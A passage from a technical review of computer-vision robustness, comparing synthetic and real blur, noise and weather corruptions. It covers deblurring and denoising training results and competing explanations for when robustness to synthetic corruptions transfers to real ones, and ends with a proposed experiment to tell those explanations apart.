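| Training images | All | Saturated | Not saturated |
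|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged frames, brightness curve ignored | 30.12 | 28.67 | 31.47 |
| Averaged frames, curve undone and reapplied | 30.90 | 29.60 | 32.13 |
| The same, with gaps filled | 30.20 | 29.06 | 31.27 |
| Gaps filled, Gaussian noise | 31.77 | 30.28 | 33.17 |
| Gaps filled, Gaussian noise, saturation | 31.83 | 30.47 | 33.12 |
| Gaps filled, saturation, camera-like noise and processing | 32.06 | 30.74 | 33.30 |
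| Real blur | 32.53 | 31.20 | 33.78 |

Filling the gaps made the blur look more natural but lowered the score by 0.7 dB. Rim and colleagues attribute the drop to the extra averaging, which removed noise. Once they added Gaussian noise to both versions, filling the gaps helped slightly (31.77 dB against 31.69 dB). The shape of the blur therefore mattered much less than the noise.

Noise probably matters so much because deblurring amplifies it. If blur reduces the contrast of a fine pattern to a tenth, a model has to multiply that pattern by ten to restore it, and any noise at the same scale grows tenfold too. Training only on noise-free blur doesn't penalize a network for amplifying noise.

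To simulate saturation, the software finds where the sharp frames reached their maximum value and brightens those places in the averaged image by a random factor, because the frames don't record how bright the light really was. Copying the correct values from the real photographs instead gave the same final score, 32.06 dB, so the random factor seems good enough here.

The last synthetic version converts the average back into raw sensor data, adds noise that depends on brightness, and repeats the camera's processing. It scored 0.23 dB higher than the version with plain Gaussian noise. Both the noise model and the processing changed, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

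A gap of 0.47 dB remained, about a fifth of the original 2.41 dB, which means roughly 11% more squared error than after training on real blur. Saturation is unlikely to be the cause, since the gap is almost the same for photographs with and without it. Rim and colleagues suggest that their simple processing steps could be improved and that there may be other factors. Some of the gap may also come from sensor misalignment rather than blur. The real training and test pairs come from the same two sensors, so a network trained on real pairs can learn any small misalignment left between the sensors. It can't learn this from synthetic pairs, because both images in each pair come from one sensor.

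A second network, MIMO-UNet, scored 28.83 dB after training on gap-filled frames without noise, 29.63 with Gaussian noise, 32.08 with the full synthesis and 32.73 with real blur. Adding Gaussian noise had produced most of SRN-DeblurNet's improvement, but MIMO-UNet got most of its improvement from the full, camera-like synthesis. The choice of training images also changed which network did better on real blur. MIMO-UNet was 1.4 dB worse than SRN-DeblurNet when both had trained on noise-free synthetic blur and 0.2 dB better when both had trained on real blur.

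Measuring how closely the synthetic images match the real ones would have been a poor substitute for these tests. Adding camera-like noise and processing made the synthetic images better training data, even though it lowered the PSNR between the synthetic and real versions of the same picture from 36.03 to 33.18 dB. The PSNR fell because two random noise patterns never agree pixel by pixel.

### Real blur from other cameras

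Models trained on one real dataset also have trouble transferring to others. Rim and colleagues trained SRN-DeblurNet separately on three real datasets and tested each trained model on all three. RealBlur, which was also used to test the object detectors trained on simulated camera shake, was captured with a Sony camera, while BSD was captured with a machine-vision camera. The table gives PSNR in dB.

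| Trained on | RealBlur | BSD | RSBlur |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealBlur | 30.79 | 29.67 | 29.86 |
| BSD | 28.66 | 33.35 | 30.89 |
| RSBlur | 29.86 | 30.85 | 32.53 |

Models trained on another camera's real blur did no better on RSBlur's photographs than models trained on plain averages of RSBlur's own sharp frames (30.90). Real images are therefore not necessarily good training data for a particular camera.

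Rim and colleagues also blurred single sharp frames from GOPRO with random blur kernels, without averaging frames. A model trained on these images scored 29.28 dB on RealBlur. Adding Gaussian noise to the training images raised the score to 29.50 dB, adding saturation as well raised it to 30.40, and matching the noise and processing to the Sony camera raised it to 30.75. Training on real images from the same camera gave 30.79 dB. Saturation made the largest difference here, probably because RealBlur contains many night scenes with bright lights.

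This is the best evidence that synthetic blur can work for restoration, though the near-tie doesn't prove that the synthetic images were as realistic as the real ones. Greater variety in the synthetic images may have made up for some lack of realism. Training on both kinds of images reached 31.17 dB, so each kind evidently contributed something the other lacked.

The Sony settings didn't carry over to other cameras. On BSD, they lowered the kernel-based version's score from 30.31 to 29.72 dB. This isn't a serious obstacle if a team knows which camera its users have, since rough settings that Rim and colleagues estimated from public sources still gave 30.55 dB on RealBlur. But a team can't tune its synthesis this way when its photographs come from many unknown cameras.

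### How real noise differs from added Gaussian noise

Denoising research has had the same problem for longer. For decades, researchers mostly trained and tested denoisers on images with added Gaussian noise. Real noise differs from this in strength and in how it spreads across the image.

The strength depends on the light. A sensor counts photons, and a count that averages 10,000 typically varies by about 100, while one that averages 100 varies by about 10. Plötz and Roth (2017), in *Benchmarking Denoising Algorithms with Real Photographs*, use the standard approximation

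$$\sigma^2(y) = \beta_1 y + \beta_2$$

where y is the noise-free brightness, β₁ sets the part of the noise that grows with light and β₂ the constant part from the electronics.

Camera processing then changes this noise. In the photon example, the noise in the bright area is ten times that in the dark one. If the bright area is white, a typical brightness curve makes the noise slightly stronger in the dark area than in the bright one, because it stretches dark tones much more than bright tones.

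Processing also spreads noise between pixels. Each point on an ordinary sensor records only red, green or blue, and the camera estimates the two missing colours from neighbouring points. A random error at one point therefore affects its neighbours and other colours, so the photograph has small coloured blotches instead of independent specks. A denoiser trained on independent specks can easily treat the blotches as detail and leave them in.

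In *Toward Convolutional Blind Denoising of Real Photographs*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2018) measured the two effects separately. They trained their network, CBDNet, on four kinds of synthetic noise and tested it on the real photographs that Plötz and Roth collected.

| Synthetic noise in training | PSNR on real photographs (dB) |
|---|---|
| Gaussian | 32.52 |
| Brightness-dependent | 33.70 |
| Gaussian, then camera processing | 37.41 |
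| Brightness-dependent, then camera processing | 37.57 |

Simulating the camera's processing raised CBDNet's score by 4.9 dB, which cuts the squared error to about a third. Brightness-dependent noise added 1.2 dB without the processing but only 0.2 dB with it. ImageNet-C's shot noise also depends on brightness, but its code adds the noise to finished photographs, so it leaves out the camera processing that helped CBDNet most.

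### Denoisers tested on real photographs

Researchers need a clean version of the same photograph to score a denoiser on real noise. Plötz and Roth photographed each scene twice from a tripod, once at a high ISO setting and once at the lowest setting with a proportionally longer exposure, which leaves very little noise. They then corrected small shifts and changes in light between the two shots. Their Darmstadt Noise Dataset (DND) covers 50 scenes and four cameras.

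The table shows the scores, in dB, of five of the eight denoisers tested, measured on the finished photographs. In the first two columns, the denoiser worked on the raw sensor data, before camera processing. "Evened out" means a mathematical transformation first made the noise about equally strong at all brightness levels.

| Denoiser | Raw data | Raw data, noise evened out | Finished photograph |
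|---|---|---|---|
| BM3D | 37.86 | 37.95 | 34.61 |
| WNNM | 37.64 | 37.97 | 34.44 |
| K-SVD | 36.69 | 37.72 | 36.55 |
| MLP | 33.74 | 36.83 | 34.14 |
| TNRD | 35.69 | 36.22 | 29.92 |

The finished photographs scored 29.98 dB before any denoising, and TNRD, which was trained on images with Gaussian noise, did not improve that score. It did much better on raw data, where the noise is still nearly independent from pixel to pixel.

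Plötz and Roth emphasise that BM3D, a 2007 method that filters similar patches of an image together, beat newer methods that had outperformed it on Gaussian noise. Gaussian noise was therefore a poor basis for ranking methods as well as for training them. The reversal is clearest for the two trained networks, MLP and TNRD. WNNM, which also relies on similar patches, nearly matched BM3D once the noise level had been evened out.

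Some of MLP's loss must come from training on the wrong strength of noise rather than the wrong kind. Its available versions were trained for noise with a standard deviation of 10, 25 or 35 on a scale from 0 to 255, but the noise in the raw photographs averaged about 2.7. This explanation doesn't apply to TNRD, which Plötz and Roth trained at ten strengths covering the range in their photographs.

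Smartphones have smaller sensors than dedicated cameras, and their photos are noisier. *A High-Quality Denoising Dataset for Smartphone Cameras* (Abdelhamed, Lin and Brown, 2018) introduced the Smartphone Image Denoising Dataset (SIDD), which has about 30,000 noisy images of ten indoor scenes, taken with five phones under various settings. The researchers took 150 pictures in a row for each setting, aligned them and combined them into a nearly noise-free image.

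On the finished photographs, DnCNN, a widely used denoising network, came last of thirteen methods at 23.66 dB. BM3D scored 25.65 dB, and a version of K-SVD came first with 27.51 dB. Abdelhamed and colleagues then trained DnCNN on raw data from their own phones, with either real noise or Gaussian noise of the same average strength. Training on real noise gave better results at both low and high noise levels, and DnCNN now outperformed BM3D. The architecture could evidently remove real noise, and the earlier low score was due to the training data.

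### Results from 2025 and 2026

Denoisers trained only on Gaussian noise still do poorly on real photographs. *Transforming Noise Distributions with Histogram Matching* (2025) found this for one such denoiser, and improved its results by first making the photograph's noise more like Gaussian noise.

In at least one test, training on better synthetic noise worked nearly as well as training on real noise. *GuidNoise* (2025) trained a generative model to imitate SIDD's noise. DnCNN scored 37.07 dB on SIDD's validation images after training on the imitation and 37.16 dB after training on real noise. Song and Rodríguez Muñoz (2026), in *Parametric Gaussian Noise Mixer (PGNM)*, found a larger gap of 0.72 dB for the best of the noise generators they compared. Their training procedure differed and they trained only one network per noise source, so the two gaps aren't directly comparable.

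Both methods copy noise from real pairs of clean and noisy photographs. They show that software can reproduce a phone's noise once somebody has measured it, but not that a generic noise filter transfers.

For deblurring, *GS-RealBlur* (2026) repeats the comparison of real and synthetic blur from the same scenes. On RealBlur, a model trained on real blur scored 27.48 dB and one trained on synthetic blur scored 27.11 dB. This 0.37 dB gap is similar to the one that remained in Rim and colleagues' work, although the sharp training targets here were computer renderings. *Toward Generalizable Deblurring* (2026) still describes substantial gaps between synthetic and real blur, and between datasets. It addresses them by training on many kinds of blur and then fine-tuning on real photographs.

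Recent simulators model more of the camera. *RealVDeblur* (2026) averages 121 rendered views to make each frame with camera shake. It then simulates the camera's processing, because rendered images lack both noise and that processing. Lee, Kim and Cho (2026), in *Realistic Compound-Lens Defocus Blur Synthesis*, simulate how light passes through different lenses and how defocus varies with distance. They report that models trained on their images worked better across devices than models trained on existing datasets, including real ones. This fits the earlier finding that real blur from one camera is poor training data for another.

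### What this means for the claim about blur

Robustness to synthetic blur predicted robustness to real blur for ten classifiers. The deblurring results don't contradict this, but they show that it doesn't extend to every task that involves blur. ImageNet-C's blur filters have several of the faults that Rim and colleagues found in averaged frames. They add no sensor noise, turn bright lights into dim smears and don't account for the brightness curve. The filters still ranked the classifiers fairly well, but the same faults lowered deblurring networks' scores by 2 dB or more.

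The deblurring networks also differ from the ten classifiers in their training, since they had trained almost entirely on blur and none of the classifiers had trained on it. A closer comparison is with the object detectors that trained on simulated camera shake and recovered about half of the performance they had lost to real shake. There is no equivalent figure for deblurring on RSBlur, because Rim and colleagues don't give the PSNR of the blurred photographs before restoration. Even the networks with the crudest synthetic training may have improved the photographs considerably.

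## Why some corruptions transfer and others do not

Synthetic blur ranked classifiers well for real blur, but deblurring networks trained on averaged video frames did poorly on real photographs. Among segmentation models, crude synthetic snow tracked real snow closely, while synthetic fog hardly tracked real fog. There are four main explanations for results like these:

- Physical fidelity: a filter transfers if it changes an image in roughly the way that a lens, a moving camera or the weather does.
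- Spatial frequency: robustness carries over between corruptions that damage the same scale of detail.
- Similarity to the training images: a network copes with a corruption if it has trained on something that affects its internal features in a similar way.
- Several changes at once: robustness to a corruption has little effect on a test set that also changes the objects, viewpoints and selection of photographs.

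More than one of these could be true, but they make different predictions.

### Physical fidelity

A badly focused lens spreads the light from each point over a disc. For a simple lens with aperture diameter D and focal length f, focused at distance s, a point at distance d produces a disc of diameter

$$c = \frac{D f}{s - f}\cdot\frac{|d - s|}{d}$$

With the lens focused at 2 metres, the blur discs for objects 300 metres away are only about 10% larger than for objects 20 metres away. ImageNet-C uses one disc for the whole picture, which causes little error over that range but more for objects close to the camera. Camera shake that turns the camera likewise shifts near and distant objects by about the same amount in the picture, while shake that moves it sideways shifts near objects more.

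Fog depends far more on distance, which ImageNet-C's filter ignores. For a subject at a single distance, however, the filter is better than it looks. If its random cloud pattern has the value 1 everywhere, its formula becomes

$$x_{\text{foggy}} = x\,t + m\,(1 - t), \qquad t = \frac{m}{m + c}$$

where c is now the cloud strength and m the brightest value in the photograph. This is exactly the standard optical model, with transmission t and fog of brightness m. The remaining faults are the cloud pattern and the missing distances, which should matter more for a street than for a close photograph of one dog. A limited search found no study that compared the two cases.

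The correlation between synthetic brightness and real night is weak, as we would expect if transfer depends on how closely a synthetic corruption resembles the real one. The synthetic version brightens a daytime picture, while night darkens the scene, adds sensor noise and replaces the sun with lamps.

*3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* tests the effect of taking distance into account when corrupting images. To put part of a scene out of focus, the software splits the scene into layers by distance, blurs each layer according to its distance from the plane in focus, and recombines them. For camera shake, it turns the picture into a cloud of coloured points in space, renders views along a moving camera's path, fills any gaps and combines the views. Where a corruption has a counterpart in ImageNet-C, the researchers matched the strength of the two versions, using a standard measure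 of similarity to the clean image.

These methods need a distance for every pixel, which most datasets lack, but a network can use a single image to estimate the distances. When the researchers corrupted the same images once with true distances and once with estimated ones, a model's errors on the two versions correlated at 0.79.

Labelled photographs with real corruption were too scarce for a direct test, so the researchers used the commercial program Adobe After Effects to make 200 realistic out-of-focus pictures. One network's errors on these correlated at 0.80 with its errors on the depth-aware versions. The correlation was much lower for ImageNet-C's defocus blur, so the result isn't just due to some scenes being harder. But the After Effects pictures are also synthetic, and a correlation across pictures for one network doesn't show that the depth-aware blur would rank different networks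 correctly.

The researchers also used the corruptions for training. The next table shows results for a network that estimates which way each visible surface faces. "Flat" corruptions are those of ImageNet-C, which ignore distance. The first three columns give the average error multiplied by 100, and the last gives the error in degrees on photographs with no added corruption.

| Further training | Flat corruptions | Depth-aware corruptions | After Effects focus blur | Ordinary photographs |
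|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.43 | 6.13 | 7.84 | 24.42 |
| Flat corruptions | 5.78 | 5.94 | 6.50 | 23.67 |
| Flat and depth-aware corruptions | 5.32 | 5.42 | 4.94 | 24.65 |

Adding depth-aware training reduced the error on After Effects blur by 24%, compared with 8% on flat corruptions. Fidelity could explain the larger reduction, but so could similarity to the training images, since the training included depth-aware focus blur. The error on ordinary photographs rose slightly, though the researchers warn that results on this test can vary a lot. For real corruptions, they show examples from a camera and YouTube videos but give no scores.

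The strongest evidence that realistic synthetic corruptions transfer better comes from image restoration, where making synthetic blur more like camera blur closed about four fifths of the gap to training on real blur. But one step toward realism, filling the gaps between video frames, lowered the score until Rim and colleagues added noise.

Fidelity doesn't explain why synthetic snow tracked real snow so closely, even though the filter puts no snow on the ground, or why synthetic frost tracked real fog better than synthetic fog did. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that frost and fog may have moderately similar effects on models because the frost filter lays a semi-transparent picture over the photograph. But the fog filter also covers the photograph with a pale layer, so this doesn't explain why frost did better. Perhaps the reason is that frost, like real fog, hides some parts of a picture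 more than others, but this explanation, like theirs, is a guess made after seeing the result.

The claim that synthetic snow is realistic in the respects that matter to a network supports fidelity as an explanation for transfer only if researchers name those respects in advance and measure them. Otherwise, someone could make the same claim about any filter that happened to transfer.

### Spatial frequency

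Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from broad ones that change slowly to fine ones that alternate from pixel to pixel. A pattern's spatial frequency ν is the number of waves per pixel. The image's spectrum X(ν) gives the strength of each pattern.

The averaging in a blur filter lowers the height of a wave, because peaks and troughs partly cancel, and the finer the wave, the more they cancel. The blurred spectrum is therefore the original multiplied by a falling curve K(ν), which for a Gaussian blur of width s pixels is

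$$Y(\nu) = K(\nu)\,X(\nu), \qquad K(\nu) = e^{-2\pi^2 s^2 \nu^2}$$

With s = 2, a wave 50 pixels long keeps 97% of its height, one 10 pixels long keeps 45%, and one 4 pixels long keeps less than 1%. The curves for other blurs also fall, though less smoothly.

Adding an independent random number to each pixel has a different effect. Such noise has no preferred scale, so on average it adds the same power σ² at every frequency:

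$$Y(\nu) = X(\nu) + N(\nu), \qquad \mathbb{E}\,|N(\nu)|^2 = \sigma^2$$

The power of a typical photograph falls roughly as 1/ν², where ν is spatial frequency, so the ratio of noise power to image power rises roughly as ν². This ratio is about 156 times higher for waves 4 pixels long than for waves 50 pixels long. Noise therefore mainly hides fine detail, which blur removes, so a network that relies on broad patterns should do fairly well on both.

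Lowering the contrast multiplies the amplitude X(ν) of every pattern in the image by the same constant a. The change, (a − 1)X(ν), is mostly at low frequencies only because most of a photograph's power is there.

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, used spatial frequency to explain why training on noise improves accuracy on some corruptions and lowers it on others. They compared ResNet-50s trained normally, trained on noisy images, and trained and tested on images with either the finest or the broadest patterns filtered out. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

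| Test images | Ordinary | Trained on noise | Finest patterns removed | Broadest patterns removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.2 | 74.3 | 70.8 | 75.0 |
| Gaussian noise | 44.9 | 69.6 | 49.0 | 39.8 |
| Defocus blur | 50.2 | 52.9 | 58.0 | 44.1 |
| Frosted glass blur | 41.9 | 52.2 | 60.0 | 34.6 |
| Zoom blur | 36.6 | 36.5 | 41.8 | 28.3 |
| Fog | 57.2 | 47.4 | 40.3 | 64.6 |
| Contrast | 44.5 | 35.8 | 34.7 | 49.1 |

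Removing the finest patterns raised accuracy on noise and all three blurs but lowered it on fog and contrast. Removing the broadest patterns had the opposite effect. These results fit the frequency explanation well.

Training on noise must do more than teach a network to ignore fine detail, because it helps little with blur. It raised accuracy by 25 points on noise but by only 3 on defocus blur, and it made no difference to accuracy on zoom blur. On real blurry photographs from Flickr, training on speckle noise reduced errors by less than 2 points.

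Yin and colleagues also tested the frequency explanation directly, and it failed. They trained a CIFAR-10 network with random noise that had the same average strength at each frequency as the change caused by synthetic fog. This training should have helped with fog if frequency were all that mattered, but accuracy fell from 96.1% to 90.9% in the mildest fog and from 74.3% to 46.3% in the strongest.

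One suggested explanation is that a network can learn to ignore fine detail but not broad patterns, because broad patterns hold most of a photograph's content. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) adds that noise in these broad patterns destroys the normal statistics of a photograph. Another likely reason is that fog lowers the contrast of a scene whereas added noise puts new shapes into it, a difference the average spectrum doesn't show.

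Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues (2022), in *Models Out Of Line*, applied the same analysis to a natural dataset shift. CIFAR-10.1 is a second test set for CIFAR-10, much as ImageNetV2 is for ImageNet. They found that CIFAR-10.1 differs from the original mainly at low frequencies, as do brightness and contrast corruptions, while blurs mainly affect middle frequencies and noises high ones.

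Frequency might explain some of the correlation coefficients that Taori and colleagues published. Robustness on ImageNetV2 correlated more closely with robustness to brightness than to defocus blur, and hardly at all with robustness to Gaussian noise, which is the order we would expect if frequency mattered. But nobody predicted this order in advance, and the spectra come from a different dataset, CIFAR-10.1. That dataset has no clean counterpart for each photograph, so Fridovich-Keil and colleagues had to compare average spectra for whole classes, which would miss an unfamiliar viewpoint or a different breed of dog.

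They also gradually replaced the strengths of an image's wave patterns with those from another image while keeping the waves' positions, which preserves outlines. For 33 versions of CLIP, how steady a model's predictions stayed during this change often accounted for at least 90% of the variation in accuracy on shifted images. But all 33 were mixtures of different training stages of three networks, so they provide much less evidence than 33 separate models would. Across all the models and shifts they tested, no measure consistently explained robustness.

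Several earlier results are also hard to explain by frequency. Synthetic weather mainly changes low frequencies, yet it predicted performance on real blurry photographs about as well as synthetic blur did. Snow, frost and fog are all low-frequency corruptions, so frequency can't explain why their correlations with real weather differ so much.

Frequency alone also doesn't explain the results from image restoration. A real blurred photograph and an average of sharp frames taken at the same moment record the same movement, so the blur's frequency response K(ν) should be nearly the same for both, yet training on the averages worked much worse than training on real photographs. Frequency helps explain why the noise missing from the averages mattered, since undoing the blur means dividing by K(ν), which amplifies noise most at the frequencies that the blur weakened most. But it doesn't explain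 the effect of saturated pixels, because cutting off bright values is not a multiplication of the spectrum. It also doesn't explain why one deblurring network needed a realistic simulation of the camera while another got most of its improvement from plain Gaussian noise.

### Similarity to the training images

Mintun and colleagues began by training networks on overlaid copies of images, using one basic change at a time, and testing them on motion blur. Geometric changes such as shifts helped, but colour changes did not. None of the networks had trained on motion blur, but overlaid copies of a shifted image look much like it.

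To measure this kind of similarity, they took an ordinary network and used its last hidden layer to turn each image x into a list of numbers f̂(x), its features. The effect of an alteration t is the average change it makes to the features over a set of images:

$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\hat f(t(x)) - \hat f(x)\big]$$

They then drew 100,000 random samples a from an augmentation method and recorded how close the nearest one came to the average effect of a corruption c:

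$$d = \min_{a}\ \big\|\,f(a) - \mathbb{E}_c[f(c)]\,\big\|$$

They use the nearest sample because a network seems to need only a few relevant examples. When they trained networks on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the mixture was impulse noise. An average over all the samples would have made the mixture look less and less relevant as the share of impulse noise fell.

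Mintun and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on each of the 512 possible combinations of nine basic image changes. The networks usually did better on corruptions closer to their training images, and the rank correlation between this distance and error was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions. Brightness was an exception, and distance also did not predict the error on fog for AutoAugment, a method that learns which changes to apply. Brightness and fog had the two weakest correlations in the study of real weather too, but this may be a coincidence.

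Similarity between corruptions explains one result that frequency doesn't. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, training on noise raised accuracy on frosted glass blur by 10 points, far more than on the other two blurs, although Fridovich-Keil and colleagues put all three in the same frequency group. In the distance measurements, frosted glass blur behaves more like noise than like blur, probably because it swaps pixels at random.

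If augmentation helps mainly with similar corruptions, its benefits should shrink on dissimilar ones. To test this, Mintun and colleagues designed 30 new corruptions and kept the ten whose effects on the features were farthest from ImageNet-C's. These included sparkles, a checkerboard and wave patterns. The researchers chose the strengths so that an ordinary ResNet-50 would do about as badly on the new set, ImageNet-C-bar, as on ImageNet-C. They fixed the selection method before seeing how any augmentation performed. The table gives error rates in per cent and improvements over the ordinary network in percentage points.

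| Training | Error, ImageNet-C | Error, ImageNet-C-bar | Gain, ImageNet-C | Gain, ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Style transfer | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| ANT | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
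| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

The robustness gain from every augmentation method shrank on the new corruptions. Patch Gaussian, which adds only noise, kept about an eighth of its gain, while AugMix and DeepAugment kept more than half. A method that changes images in more varied ways is more likely to produce something close to an unfamiliar corruption. Five networks whose robustness didn't come mainly from augmentation showed no consistent decline, so the new corruptions aren't simply harder.

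The results still depend on the choice of corruptions. AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have been hardly better than ordinary training if two of the ten corruptions had been left out. The distance also gives some odd results. One of the new noises came out as very unlike ImageNet-C, although the researchers consider it similar to impulse noise. And style transfer lost two thirds of its gain, although its images don't obviously resemble any ImageNet-C corruption.

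Mintun and colleagues suggest that similarity may explain why Hendrycks and colleagues reached different conclusions from Taori and colleagues. Mintun's group didn't measure the distance to any real corruption, so this remains a hypothesis, but training experiments on real images partly support it. Training with simulated camera shake recovered about half of the performance that object detectors lost to real shake, while AugMix alone recovered very little. In the studio experiment, a short final round of training on real camera variations improved performance on those variations but hardly at all on ImageNet-C.

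The fog experiments are harder to explain, because the lightest artificial fog gave the best results even on dense real fog. Augmentation similarity also can't easily explain the correlations for real weather, because the segmentation models differed mainly in architecture.

Newer models may have been trained on images that already contain the corruption. Li and colleagues compared LAION, a large web collection, with two sets of corrupted images. They used FID, which measures how much the distributions of a network's features differ between two collections. The FID was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for LAION-C, their own set of artificial distortions, so ImageNet-C was closer to LAION by this measure. Models also performed much worse on LAION-C, but this is weak evidence that its distortions are unfamiliar, because the researchers deliberately made the highest level so strong that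 people or a standard network could only guess.

### Several changes at once

Even if robustness to synthetic blur carried over perfectly to real blur, it might hardly show on a test set that changed other things as well. Suppose a test set changes k things, and a model's robustness on it is the sum of its robustness to each. If the k kinds of robustness vary equally between models and are unrelated, robustness to any one of them correlates with the total at

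$$r = \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}$$

The correlation is 0.71 for two changes, 0.50 for four and 0.24 for seventeen. The correlation of 0.24 observed on ImageNetV2 would therefore fit seventeen separate changes, but it would also fit only two if corruption were one of them and accounted for about 6% of the variation.

The different kinds of robustness probably aren't unrelated. If each pair correlates at q, the formula becomes

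$$r = \sqrt{\frac{1 + (k-1)\,q}{k}}$$

With q = 0.3, even seventeen changes give a correlation of 0.58. A shift that combines several changes can therefore produce a correlation near zero only if robustness to corruption is only weakly related to robustness to the other changes, or if corruption is a very small part of the shift.

*An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* reports controlled experiments on combined shifts with more than 100,000 trained models. In one set of simple drawings, where the task is to name a shape, the researchers can make the background colour match the shape in the training images only, leave some object colours out of the training images, or do both. Combined shifts usually lowered accuracy more than single ones, but adding an easy shift to a hard one often made little further difference. Methods that helped with one kind of shift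 also tended to help with the others, which suggests that q is above zero. None of the controlled shifts was a corruption such as blur or fog, so it is uncertain how far the results apply here.

This explanation fits the contrast between the Flickr photographs, where blur was the intended difference, and the French shops, where the buildings and signs changed too. It also fits the results on the photographs taken by blind people, where about three quarters of the lost accuracy seemed to come from dataset shift rather than visible flaws.

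However, the number of changes alone does not reliably predict whether robustness will transfer. DeepAugment and AugMix helped far more on ImageNet-R's artistic renditions than on ImageNetV2, whose collectors tried to change only the photographs. How much of a shift resembles a corruption of colour or texture probably matters more than the number of changes.

The real snow and fog pictures come from the same dataset, so having several changes at once also can't explain why synthetic snow transferred so much better than synthetic fog. The results on photographs by blind people are hard to explain this way too. Comparing flawed with unflawed pictures from that collection removes much of the dataset shift, yet robustness interventions still showed almost no benefit.

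### An experiment to separate the explanations

Most tests of these explanations included no real corruptions. The exceptions are mainly studies of restoration and sensor noise, which made the simulation more realistic step by step and tested each version on real images. But each step also made the training images more similar to the test images, so even these studies can't separate the effect of realism from the effect of that similarity.

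Fog would suit a decisive experiment because its effect depends strongly on distance. Researchers could install fixed cameras at many street sites, measure the distances with a laser scanner, and photograph the same buildings, signs and trees in clear weather and in fog. They would then give four copies of one network extra training on clear pictures from elsewhere, using a different alteration for each copy: depth-aware fog, ImageNet-C's fog, ImageNet-C's frost, or random noise with the average spectrum of the changes caused by real fog. A fifth copy would get the same amount of extra training on unaltered pictures.

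To keep the comparison fair, the researchers would set each alteration to a strength at which an ordinary network makes equally many mistakes. They would also calculate Mintun and colleagues' distance from each alteration to real fog before testing, using a separate set of paired photographs. The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Predicted result |
|---|---|
| Physical fidelity | Depth-aware fog gives the largest gain in real fog |
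| Spatial frequency | Noise with the spectrum of real fog helps about as much as synthetic fog |
| Similarity to the training images | The smaller the measured distance, the larger the gain, even if frost is closest |
| Several changes at once | All the gains shrink on foggy photographs with new places, objects and cameras |

If depth-aware fog also had the smallest distance, fidelity and similarity would again predict the same winner. The researchers could then add an unrealistic filter designed to have an even smaller distance.

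The experiment would need a few thousand labelled objects. If exactly one of two networks is right on 15% of n objects, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is about √(0.15/n). With 3,000 objects, this is 0.7 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a difference of 2 points. The objects would have to come from many sites and days, because objects in the same picture share the same fog. The researchers should also train each network several times to measure how much the results vary by chance.

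An easier version could use the existing pairs of sharp and blurred photographs in RSBlur. These have no object labels, but a strong detector's predictions on the sharp photographs could serve as reference labels, as in the study of detectors and camera shake. This version would be a weaker test of fidelity, because distance affects blur less than it affects fog.
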